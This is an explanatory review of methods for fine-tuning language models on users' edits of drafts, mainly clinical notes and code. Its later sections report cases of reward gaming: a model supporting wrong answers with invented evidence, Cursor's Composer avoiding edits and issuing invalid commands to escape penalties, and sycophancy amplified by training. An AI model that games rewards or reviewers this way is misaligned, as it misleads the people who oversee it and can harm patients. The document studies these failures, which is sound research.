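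Running the code isn't always practical. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that each repository may need its own environment, and that judging code without running it takes fewer resources but can be swayed by style. The two approaches can also be combined, with a language model suggesting an input on which the versions might differ and a program running both to check. A confirmed difference shows that the substance changed, but failing to find one doesn't show that it stayed the same. According to Saghatchian and colleagues, Miltiadis Allamanis and Pengcheng Yin used language models in this way in 2025.

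### When the same output isn't enough

An edit can leave every returned value unchanged and still matter to the people who use, maintain or attack the program:

| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Look up patients in an index instead of searching a list | A nightly job takes minutes instead of hours |
| Compare secret keys in a way that always takes the same time | Attackers can't work out the key from response times |
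| Delete a line that writes patients' names to a log | Support staff no longer see the names |
| Make a saved file readable only by its owner | Other users of the computer can't open it |
| Replace "Error 17" with "Dose above daily maximum" | The nurse knows what to correct |
| Change a comment from "dose in mg" to "dose in micrograms" | The next programmer enters a different number |

The benchmarks mostly don't measure these effects. Li, Wei et al. deliberately count two CUDA programs as equivalent even if one is much faster. Saghatchian et al. and Shu et al. removed comments from the code, so their results don't cover warnings in documentation.

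A developer can define "output" more broadly and compare running time, log entries, file permissions and network requests as well as returned values. But this will also flag harmless edits, such as a corrected typo in a log message. As with notes and contracts, someone has to decide which effects matter and to whom. Comments and error messages need the methods used for prose, because running the code can't show how a reader will understand them.

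### What developers change after accepting AI code

Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, sorted real edits partly by their effect on behaviour. They collected 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers who had accepted suggestions in a popular code editor. An extension saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second, and the researchers discarded versions saved within ten seconds of the previous one. GPT-5-mini then labelled the edits:

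| Type of edit | Share of saved versions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changing functionality | 56% | Add a method, change the logic |
| Improving quality | 14% | Fix syntax, add a comment |
| Customising | 10% | Rename a variable, change a fixed value |
| Removing the suggestion | 9% | Delete it or comment it out |

The model agreed with human raters on 94% of 120 sampled pairs. But the categories don't separate material edits from surface ones. The prompt defines customising as keeping "the same behavior" while changing names or fixed values. Under that definition, changing `age < 12` to `age < 18` would be customising, although it changes the dose for patients aged 12 to 17. The quality category includes adding a missing bracket, even though the program may not run without it.

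The share would be 65% if only functionality edits and removals changed behaviour, and 89% if all the customising and quality edits did too. Liang and colleagues could not narrow this range by running the code because the files came without tests.

A change in behaviour also doesn't mean the draft was wrong. Adding a method counts as changing functionality, even if the developer is just writing the next part of the program. Edits were somewhat more common at the beginning and end of a suggestion, which the researchers think is partly because people connect it to other code or extend it. Functionality edits came an average of 59 minutes after acceptance, compared with 24 minutes for removals.

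Other studies measure how much AI-written code developers keep or how often they edit it. Liang and colleagues cite two such studies. In one, by Baumann and colleagues, developers kept 44% of the code that AI agents wrote. In the other, by Nam and colleagues at Google, developers directly edited the code 62% of the time after accepting an AI edit. Neither figure distinguishes bug fixes from changes like renaming a variable.

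The percentages by type also depend on whether all saved versions are counted or only first edits. A typical suggestion had four saved versions, but the average was about nine and one had 424, so a few long editing sessions strongly influence the totals. A developer can save dozens of versions while extending a function but usually needs only one to delete it. Removals therefore make up only 9% of all saved versions, although 21% of developers' first edits removed the suggestion.

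## Training models on edits

A developer can use people's edits to train the model that wrote the drafts. Each record contains the context x (such as a patient's earlier notes), the draft y and the final version y′. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* points out that each record provides three training signals.

### Three signals in one record

In the formulas below, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained writes the text y in context x, and π₀(y | x) is the same probability for the original model.

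The simplest method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. It treats the final version as the right answer and makes it more probable:

> maximise the average of log π(y′ | x)

If the user changed nothing, this trains the model to write the same draft again.

Another method treats the record as a comparison. The user replaced y with y′, so y′ is presumably better, even if it is still far from ideal. The usual algorithm for this is direct preference optimization (DPO):

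> maximise the average of log σ(β × [log(π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)) − log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))])

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the final version and halves that of the draft, the bracket is log 4, and with β = 1, σ gives 0.8. Unedited drafts have no effect on DPO training, because y and y′ are identical and the bracket is always 0.

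The last signal is the amount of editing. The developer fits a function f(x, y) that predicts the edit distance between a draft and its final version. The model then writes new drafts, and training lowers their predicted cost:

> minimise the average of f(x, y) + β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

The second term keeps the model close to the original. This is reinforcement learning. The model gets a single number for a whole draft, and that number doesn't show which words were wrong. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses a related method to train its code-suggestion model to avoid suggestions that programmers would reject. Acceptance is an even cruder signal than edit distance, since a programmer may accept a suggestion and then rewrite half of it.

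### What the theory assumes about users

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* derives how much data each method needs, under two assumptions about users. The first is the "balance equation", where π* is the ideal model:

> chance of editing y into y′ / chance of editing y′ into y = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the ideal model would write "Do not start aspirin" 99 times as often as "Start aspirin", the equation requires users to change "Start aspirin" to "Do not start aspirin" 99 times as often as they make the opposite change. Real users may not do this. Clinicians might delete a useful warning more often than they would add it, because deleting it is quick and noticing that it is missing takes medical judgment. The equation would then imply that the ideal note leaves the warning out.

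The other assumption is that users have some chance of turning any draft into the ideal text. The two assumptions together imply that final versions are closer to the ideal than drafts. If the chance is always at least 20%, for example, the gap shrinks by at least 20%. Imitation may not close the rest of the gap, even with unlimited data, because it copies what users wrote and they may have stopped halfway. DPO doesn't have this limit, but it needs records that cover enough of the texts the model might write. Learning from cost works best when the cost is easy to predict.

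The theory defines the ideal model as the one with the lowest expected editing cost among models that stay close to the original model. If that cost is plain edit distance, the definition does not distinguish material edits from immaterial ones.

### Experiments with simulated users

The experiments build on *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In that paper, a language model read a user's past edits and described what the user seemed to want, such as "bullet points, brief". The system added this description to later prompts instead of changing the model. This reduced edit distance by about a third for summaries and almost three quarters for emails. GPT-4 simulated the user, whose hidden preferences were almost all about style. Only a few people took part in a small check.

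*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* uses the same two tasks but changes the model itself. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the drafts, and a larger model acting as the user edited them to match hidden preferences. The "strong" user applied all the preferences, and the "weak" user applied only some of them each time. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each kind of user. They then had the strong user edit 200 new drafts from each trained model. The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

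| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better on the strong user's summaries than on the weak user's, which were only partly corrected. DPO was better on emails, but when trained on the strong user's edits, it produced worse summaries than no training. Combining the two worked very well on summaries but was hardly better than no training on the weak user's emails. The researchers also tried training several models and letting an algorithm choose among them as new edits came in. This did about as well as the combined method in its worst case.

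Some models trained with DPO repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. The researchers did not test learning from cost because it was too difficult to implement.

The results suggest that imitation and preference learning complement each other when a model is learning a style. They provide little evidence about learning facts, because the simulated users wanted things like emojis or a second-person narrative. These users also worked from the same article as the model, so they had no facts of their own to add, unlike a clinician who has examined the patient.

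### Where a materiality label can enter

The simplest way to use a materiality label is to train only on records with at least one material edit. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a similar filter for translations that a stronger model had corrected. The filter keeps a draft and its correction only if an automatic score shows that the correction is an improvement. But a record with one material edit may also contain twenty surface edits, and the model will learn from all of them. Filtering by materiality also discards the drafts that users approved, which show what the model already does well.

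A more precise method uses a program to undo the surface edits in the final version, leaving a training text that differs from the draft only in substance. The program needs the exact wording of each edit.

A developer could also use the label to weight preferences, for example by multiplying a record's DPO term by 10 if it contains a material edit, but this also strengthens the preference for any surface edits in the same record. Weighting individual words is better, because DPO handles small edits poorly. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) points out that when two texts barely differ, DPO rewards and penalizes many of the same words. The shared words before the first edit cancel out, because the texts are identical up to that point. The shared words after it don't cancel, so training makes them more probable after the corrected wording and less probable after the original wording.

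Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, therefore trained on clinicians' edits word by word. Their program aligns the draft with the final version and uses a different loss for each kind of word, where p is the probability the model gives it:

> kept or added word: −log p
>
> removed word: −log(1 − p)

In Yao and colleagues' example, a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The method penalizes "takes", "one" and "daily", and rewards the other words. On GPT-2, a small model, the method scored slightly higher than DPO on word overlap with the clinicians' versions (ROUGE-1 of 0.394, against 0.379 for the better of two DPO settings).

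They also varied the weight on the words that users had added. Compared with equal weights, a higher weight made the model produce about 4% more of these words, and a lower weight about 11% fewer. So weighting affects what the model learns, and a materiality label could be used to set the weights.

But a label attached only to the changed words can fail when an edit reverses the meaning. If a clinician changes "Start aspirin tomorrow" to "Do not start aspirin tomorrow", every word of the draft remains. The method would count them all as kept and train the model to write the wrong instruction as well as the right one. DPO would at least penalize "Start" as the first word. To handle such edits, the label has to cover the whole claim that changed, including the words that stayed the same.

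Newer methods put word weights into DPO itself. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each word of the rejected text a weight between 0 and 1, so it can soften a penalty but never increase it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the model to compare the two texts and take the weights from its attention to the words. This improved results on three tests of general chat ability. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that which words matter most changes during training, so weights computed once at the start become outdated. A materiality label reflects the harm to the reader, which doesn't change during training, but the model may learn to avoid one error long before another. None of these methods takes its weights from a materiality classifier.

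### One draft under two costs

A label can also change the cost of an edit. Suppose a model drafts these instructions:

> Start aspirin tomorrow. Take paracetamol for pain, lactulose for constipation and ondansetron for nausea.

A clinician reverses the first sentence and turns the second into a list:

> Do not start aspirin tomorrow.
> - Pain: paracetamol
> - Constipation: lactulose
> - Nausea: ondansetron

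Counting only words, the reversal takes two insertions and the list takes eight changes, so the raw edit distance is 10. A weighted cost multiplies the distance of each edit by a weight, here 10 for material edits and 1 for surface edits:

> weighted cost = 10 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 28

The table shows what the model would gain by learning one of the two corrections.

| The next draft gets right | Raw edit distance | Weighted cost |
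|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 28 |
| Only the list | 2 | 20 |
| Only the aspirin | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

A model that learns only to write lists reduces its raw distance by 80%, but the patient is still told to take the wrong drug. The weighted distance gives the aspirin correction more weight than the change to a list.

The multiplier alone isn't enough for long documents. If the clinician's reformatting had changed 200 words across a whole page, the list would again outweigh the reversal, by 200 to 20. Adding a fixed amount for each material edit, whatever the edit's length, would avoid this. Classifier errors also matter more when the weights are large. If the classifier labels the reversal as a surface edit, the reversal's weighted distance falls back to the raw distance, and if it labels the list as material, the list's weighted distance rises to 80.

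A weighted cost is also harder to predict. The function f only has to learn a user's habits to predict that they will want a list, but to predict the aspirin correction, it has to detect that something in the patient's notes rules out the drug, which the drafting model failed to do.

### Material edits that a model cannot learn from

Even a perfect materiality classifier would not be enough to choose training data, because the editor may have used information the model didn't have. Suppose a clinician adds "potassium 3.1 this morning" to a summary, from a blood test that isn't in the notes the model received. The edit is material and correct, but the model could not have worked out the number from its context. If it is trained on many such records, the model can still make the edited summaries more probable by learning that summaries tend to include a potassium level and which levels are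 common. It may then invent one for a patient who never had the test.

The same edit could mislead the other two methods. DPO would teach the model to prefer summaries that include a potassium level, and a cost function could learn that drafts without one get edited.

An edit is learnable if the model could have produced the new text from its context and the developer wants it to do so in future. This is a different property from materiality:

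| | Learnable | Not learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Adds an allergy that the draft missed in the notes | Changes a dose after a call to the pharmacist |
| Surface | Applies the hospital's standard headings | Replaces "but" with "however" because one doctor prefers it |

A developer who trained only on material edits would include the pharmacist's change to the dose and leave out the standard headings. But training on the dose change would not solve the problem, because the model lacks information. The edit is still useful because it reveals this gap, which the developer might fill by giving the model access to the pharmacy's records.

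### Fine-tuning on clinicians' edits

*Actionable Feedback* tests the effect of training a model on edits it could not have made. Such edits seem to be common, since an estimated 46% of the real edited notes contained one.

The experiment uses the study's simulated edits, based on MIMIC-III, a database of real hospital records available to approved researchers. The researchers selected 5,821 hospital stays and had three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, summarise each stay from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's summary, first in clinical content and then in style. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable.

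The researchers fine-tuned each model by imitation on three versions of the edited summaries:

- the raw versions, with every edit
- versions with the ungrounded clinical edits reverted
- versions with both the ungrounded and the personal edits reverted

GPT-5.5 also chose which edits to revert and repaired any broken sentences. In a test with Qwen, leaving out the repairs made little difference.

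Training on the raw edits made the summaries cover more of what clinicians had written. On a 0-to-1 measure of medical terms shared with the clinicians' summaries, Gemma rose from 0.229 to 0.359, Qwen from 0.253 to 0.380 and Llama from 0.290 to 0.363. But the summaries also contained more claims that the patient's notes didn't support, which this measure doesn't capture. On a five-point scale for factual accuracy, Gemma fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Qwen from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama from 2.92 to 1.95.

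Reverting the ungrounded edits largely prevented the damage. Qwen's accuracy was 3.32, close to its original score, and its coverage was 0.371, almost as high as with raw edits. Gemma's accuracy rose to 3.16, well above its original score. The models trained on the filtered edits also wrote longer summaries than the original models, with Qwen's average length about doubling from 109 to 220 words, so they weren't just avoiding mistakes by saying less.

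Reverting the personal edits as well gave Qwen and Llama their best scores for factual support, but their coverage improved less. The tagger identified personal edits no better than chance, so this filter probably removed many useful edits.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries from the trained and original models for ten hospital stays, judging only how well the notes supported them.

| Training text | Better supported than the original model's summary | About equal | Worse |
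|---|---|---|---|
| Raw edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits reverted | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits reverted | 5 | 1 | 4 |

This agrees with the automatic scores, but the sample was only ten stays, so the true share of raw-edit summaries that are worse could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The difference between the two filters could easily be due to chance.

The simulated edits may have been much heavier than clinicians' real edits. They nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 to 305 words. In data that Yao and colleagues collected from a real product, about 6% of the words in the edited summaries had changed. Lighter edits would add fewer unsupported claims, so raw training might do less damage, but it might also improve coverage less.

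GPT-5.5's editing was not the only cause of the damage, because training on the clinicians' original summaries also lowered all three measures of factual support in all three models. Some claims in those summaries may look unsupported only because the database lacks the notes they came from. The experiment also covers only one kind of document, and the researchers did not try DPO or learning from cost. They also did not test a materiality label, because they chose which clinical edits to revert by whether the notes supported them, regardless of how much the edits mattered to the patient.

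### How an inaccurate tagger can still help

The tagger was right about groundedness only 75% to 80% of the time, yet the filter worked. Suppose 30 of 100 edits are ungrounded and a tagger is 80% accurate on both kinds. It would flag 24 of the ungrounded edits and 14 of the 70 grounded ones. Reverting those 38 leaves 62 edits, six of them ungrounded. The ungrounded share falls from 30% to about 10%, but 14 grounded edits are lost. That loss may be acceptable in training, where the model learns from thousands of edits together. It would be much less acceptable if a hospital used the same labels to decide which individual corrections a senior doctor should see.

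The researchers tested partial filtering on Qwen by reverting a random share of the edits that the tagger had flagged as ungrounded:

| Flagged edits reverted | Coverage of medical terms | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| 0% | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 78% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 81% | 2.40 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 83% | 2.72 |
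| 100% | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Factual support improved each time more of the flagged edits were reverted, while coverage hardly changed. So the ungrounded edits caused most of the loss in factual support and little of the gain in coverage. But almost half of the total improvement in accuracy came from reverting the last quarter of the flagged edits, so much of the benefit may be lost if a tagger misses a quarter of the ungrounded edits.

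In this test, the edits that stayed in were chosen at random. A real tagger is likely to miss the same kind of edit repeatedly, such as one that adds a plausible but invented test result. The model would then be trained on a consistent pattern of invented results, which may be easier to learn than scattered errors.

When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, it made the same decision as GPT-5.5 on 82% to 83% of the edits both identified. Filtering still helped, but Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the edits.

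Wrongly reverting an edit can also do harm, because it restores wording that the clinician rejected. If the tagger misses the note that supports a correction, the training text will contain the model's original error, and training the model to imitate that text will reinforce the error. It might be safer to give the doubtful words zero weight in training, so that the model learns neither version.

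### Learning from other kinds of correction

Research on translation corrections also suggests that more feedback doesn't always produce a better model. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) describes three models trained on human corrections of machine translations to correct new ones. On a collection of literary texts with inconsistent human edits, all three models produced versions that were further from the human corrections than the unedited translations were. The models mostly copied the translation, and when they edited it, they usually changed the wrong things. Only 4% of their outputs matched the human correction. On the other collections, their edits helped on balance. A developer should therefore check whether editors make similar corrections to similar drafts before training on their edits.

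Chatbot users usually type a complaint or a request instead of editing the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on such feedback improved results on one common benchmark but not on a harder one. A strong model that rewrote an answer using the complaint did not necessarily do better than one that answered the question from scratch.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no labels. The model scores each word of its earlier answer twice, with and without the user's next message o:

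> score of a word = log(π(word | x, o, earlier words) / π(word | x, earlier words))

Training then makes words with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet". The user complains, and the method penalizes the unnecessary words after "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Qwen3-4B's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell slightly, from 9.0 to 7.8.

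The same calculation could be tried on edited documents, with the final version in place of the user's message. It might penalize the word "start" in "Start aspirin tomorrow", which word-by-word alignment counts as correct. But it would still require checking whether an edit is grounded. If a user replies "I'm allergic to penicillin" after the model has suggested amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the word "amoxicillin" becomes less probable in hindsight. Training would then penalize the model for a suggestion that may have been reasonable given the information it had.

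## Why fewer edits need not mean better drafts

Training a model to imitate final versions or to minimize editing treats an unedited draft as a success. But the reviewer may have left the draft alone because it was correct, because they overlooked an error, or because they never read it. The draft and the final version are identical in all three cases, so a materiality classifier can't distinguish between them.

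Most drafts may go unread. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every patient message. The staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and 80% of the messages got no reply. A developer who counted every draft without a recorded edit as approved would be training mostly on text that nobody sent.

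### The pilot at UC Davis

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Software drafted 7,545 visit notes for 31 doctors. The doctors checked 356 of the notes for errors and rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

| Kind of error | Notes affected | Share of notes | Rated 4 or 5 |
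|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 | 18.0% | 7 |
| Invented information | 41 | 11.5% | 9 |
| Real information recorded wrongly | 33 | 9.3% | 5 |
| Bias | 4 | 1.1% | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed.

The software's vendor measured how much the doctors edited, but because of technical problems it could supply this measurement for only 960 individual notes. Doctors left 143 of those (14.9%) unedited. Of the 960 notes, 935 came from family and internal medicine, so this result is weak evidence about other specialties.

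Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the 143 unedited notes contained errors. If serious errors were as common in these notes as in the rated ones, about eight of the 143 would contain one. Doctors presumably leave good notes unedited more often, which would lower that number. But the ratings count only errors that the doctors noticed, usually a few hours after the visit and without a systematic comparison with the transcript, so the true error rates could be higher.

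The pilot also shows that many edits don't correct errors. Doctors had no concerns about 68% of the notes they rated, yet they left only 15% of the measured notes unedited. If the two samples are comparable, doctors edited at least 53% of notes despite finding nothing wrong with them. The three ear, nose and throat specialists gave the top score to all 26 notes they rated, but changed 34% of the words in a typical note, more than doctors in any other specialty with data.

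### Errors that reviewers miss

Researchers have to know where the errors are to measure the detection rate, so they often plant them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. One draft described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

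At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, so the best detection rate for any error was at most 35%, though with only 20 doctors the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 57%. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed the error in each, at least four must have edited the message and left the error in. A classifier would detect only their other changes, and a model trained to imitate their final versions would learn from text that still contained the error.

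Wrong suggestions can also mislead people who would otherwise have been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence is called automation bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, it grows as the advice becomes harder to check.

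People miss errors in human work too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that researchers had inserted.

Review can work much better than this. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *For the record* that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in context, which may make them easier to spot than a fluent sentence with the wrong fact. O´Kane and colleagues also suggest that omissions are particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what isn't there.

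Reviewing a draft may also involve less thought than writing one. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, argue that doctors weigh information and test hypotheses while they write. They cite a hospital project in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted pre-anaesthesia assessments would worsen clinical decisions.

### When a wrong draft costs less

Suppose a patient may restart aspirin only after a wound check on Friday. A model could explain this correctly but at length, and the doctor would always shorten the explanation. Or it could write "Restart aspirin tomorrow", which is wrong but looks routine, so the doctor corrects it only if they notice the error. Let q be the detection rate for this error, M the penalty for a material edit and S the penalty for a surface edit:

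> expected cost of the wrong draft = q × M
>
> expected cost of the correct draft = S

Training favours the wrong draft whenever q is less than S/M. If M is 10 and S is 1, this means whenever doctors catch fewer than 10% of such errors. The table shows the wrong draft's average penalty for several detection rates and values of M. The correct draft's penalty is always 1.

| Detection rate | Material penalty 1 | Material penalty 10 | Material penalty 100 |
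|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (at best, in the patient messages) | 0.35 | 3.5 | 35 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1.3% (one of 79 reviews) | 0.013 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without weighting, the wrong draft is measured as needing less editing unless doctors catch the error every time. A penalty of 10 corrects this for errors that doctors catch a third of the time, and a penalty of 100 corrects it for errors they catch much less often. But no penalty helps with an error that nobody catches, because there is no edit to weight.

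A good average detection rate isn't enough either. Suppose a model can make an obvious error that doctors catch 80% of the time or a subtle one that they catch 5% of the time. The average is 42.5%, above the 10% threshold. But the obvious error carries an expected penalty of 8 and the subtle one only 0.5, so training would remove the obvious error and favour the subtle one over the correct draft. As the model learns which errors its reviewers overlook, the original average matters less.

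The wrong draft has this advantage only if it needs less trimming than the correct one. If the doctor would shorten both, the wrong draft's penalty is S plus q × M, so any detection rate above zero favours the correct draft. The risk is therefore greatest where accuracy makes a text longer or more awkward, for example because it has to include conditions, exceptions or doubts.

### Corrections that look like style

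The calculation so far assumes a perfect classifier. The example classifier at the start of this reference, with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 92%, would change both costs:

> wrong draft: q × (0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 1) = 8.2 × q
>
> correct draft: 0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 10 = about 1.7

Doctors would now have to catch about 21% of the errors, instead of 10%, before training favoured the correct draft. Missed material edits reduce the penalty for errors, and false alarms increase the penalty for drafts that needed only harmless trimming.

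A model can also learn to make the errors that the classifier penalizes least. Under the Irvine categories, which group hedges with style, the penalty would be only 1 whether the doctor corrected an overconfident diagnosis or deleted the hedge from a cautious one. If doctors missed some of the overconfident diagnoses, the model would do better by sounding certain.

This can happen even if the model has no information about the classifier, because training makes drafts that receive a low penalty more likely, regardless of why the penalty is low.

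### Models trained on approval

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained small models with rewards designed to predict human approval. One model answered questions about long passages and another wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

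Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted more of the wrong answers, and the share they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the two rewards for question answering. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tended to write.

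These results may not hold up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They acknowledge in their blog post that their evidence is partial. So the 2024 experiment shows how training on approval could go wrong, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

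More recent evidence comes from Cursor, which trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The company noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

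A drafting model could use vague wording in the same way. "Take pain relief as needed" contains no error for a doctor to correct, but it doesn't tell the patient which drug is safe. If the doctor adds the name of the drug, the classifier should record a material edit. But if the doctor often leaves the sentence unchanged, vague wording leads to fewer material edits than naming a drug and sometimes getting it wrong.

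Composer also exploited Cursor's practice of discarding examples that contained an invalid command. It learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. A hospital could create a similar loophole by discarding every record its classifier was unsure about, because the model could then avoid penalties by writing drafts whose corrections are hard to classify.

Jackson and colleagues also report that Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often than the previous version's, and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Better code would produce these changes, but users would also keep more of the code if they checked it less carefully.

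### Drafts that agree with the reviewer

A model can also avoid edits by writing what the reviewer already believes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. For light training, their result can be written as:

> change in agreement ≈ training strength × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting the user)

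Here p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training. If a model almost never agrees with a false belief, p is close to 0 and light training changes little. The effect is largest when the model agrees half the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored these with publicly available reward models, which predict the answers people prefer. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more answers and choosing the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others.

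Weighting by materiality can make this problem worse, because a large penalty multiplies the effect of reviewers' mistakes as well as their corrections. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that a patient has migraine, and the draft correctly records symptoms that point to something more serious. If the doctor deletes those symptoms, the classifier rightly labels the edit material, and the correct draft receives a penalty of 10. A draft that left out the symptoms would receive none. Without weighting, the penalty for the correct draft would be only 1.

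Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because the prompt and the judgment then reflect the same false belief. They have not tested this, but people who edit AI output are usually in that position, as when doctors edit notes of their own visits and programmers edit code they requested.

### Do users have enough at stake?

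The main reply to these worries is that users need correct results. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* argues that users' edits should be of reasonable quality because users have "a stake in solving their own problem". Jackson and colleagues argue similarly for Composer that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users trying to get something done are less forgiving.

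This is a fair objection to some of the experiments. The doctors who reviewed the patient messages were in a simulation and might have read more carefully if a real child had been ill. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were unfamiliar with the task, but they had a reason to be accurate because they earned $3 for judging an answer correctly and $1.50 for judging it incorrectly.

A user's stake in getting the draft right helps only if they can discover the error while they are still editing. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour, and a programmer whose code crashes knows that something is wrong. A doctor who signs a note that omits an allergy may never find out. The patient has the greatest stake but usually doesn't edit the note, and if they have a reaction a year later, another doctor will probably treat it.

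Composer's case also shows that motivated users don't guarantee a good training signal. Its users had good reason to want working code and could reject bad edits. The model still learned to avoid editing, because the reward was based on what users did with the code, not on what they would have wanted the agent to write.

All the doctors at UC Davis were responsible for their own notes, but they checked or rewrote them to very different degrees. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A developer can't assume that text left unchanged by the first doctor means the same as text left unchanged by the second.

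### Checking drafts against the source

One remedy is to give the model a second penalty that doesn't depend on the reviewer. Another language model, usually called a judge, checks the draft for errors against the recording or other source. *ContextRL* (2026) found that judges given more reference information caught more answers that were confident but wrong. It also found that training on data with more wrong answers marked as right lowered performance on most tests.

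LLM judges are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, though. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them on clinical notes, each paired with a version containing one error. They measured how reliably a judge gave the faulty version the lower score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. A drafting model trained against such a judge could learn that leaving out a doubtful fact is safer than stating it.

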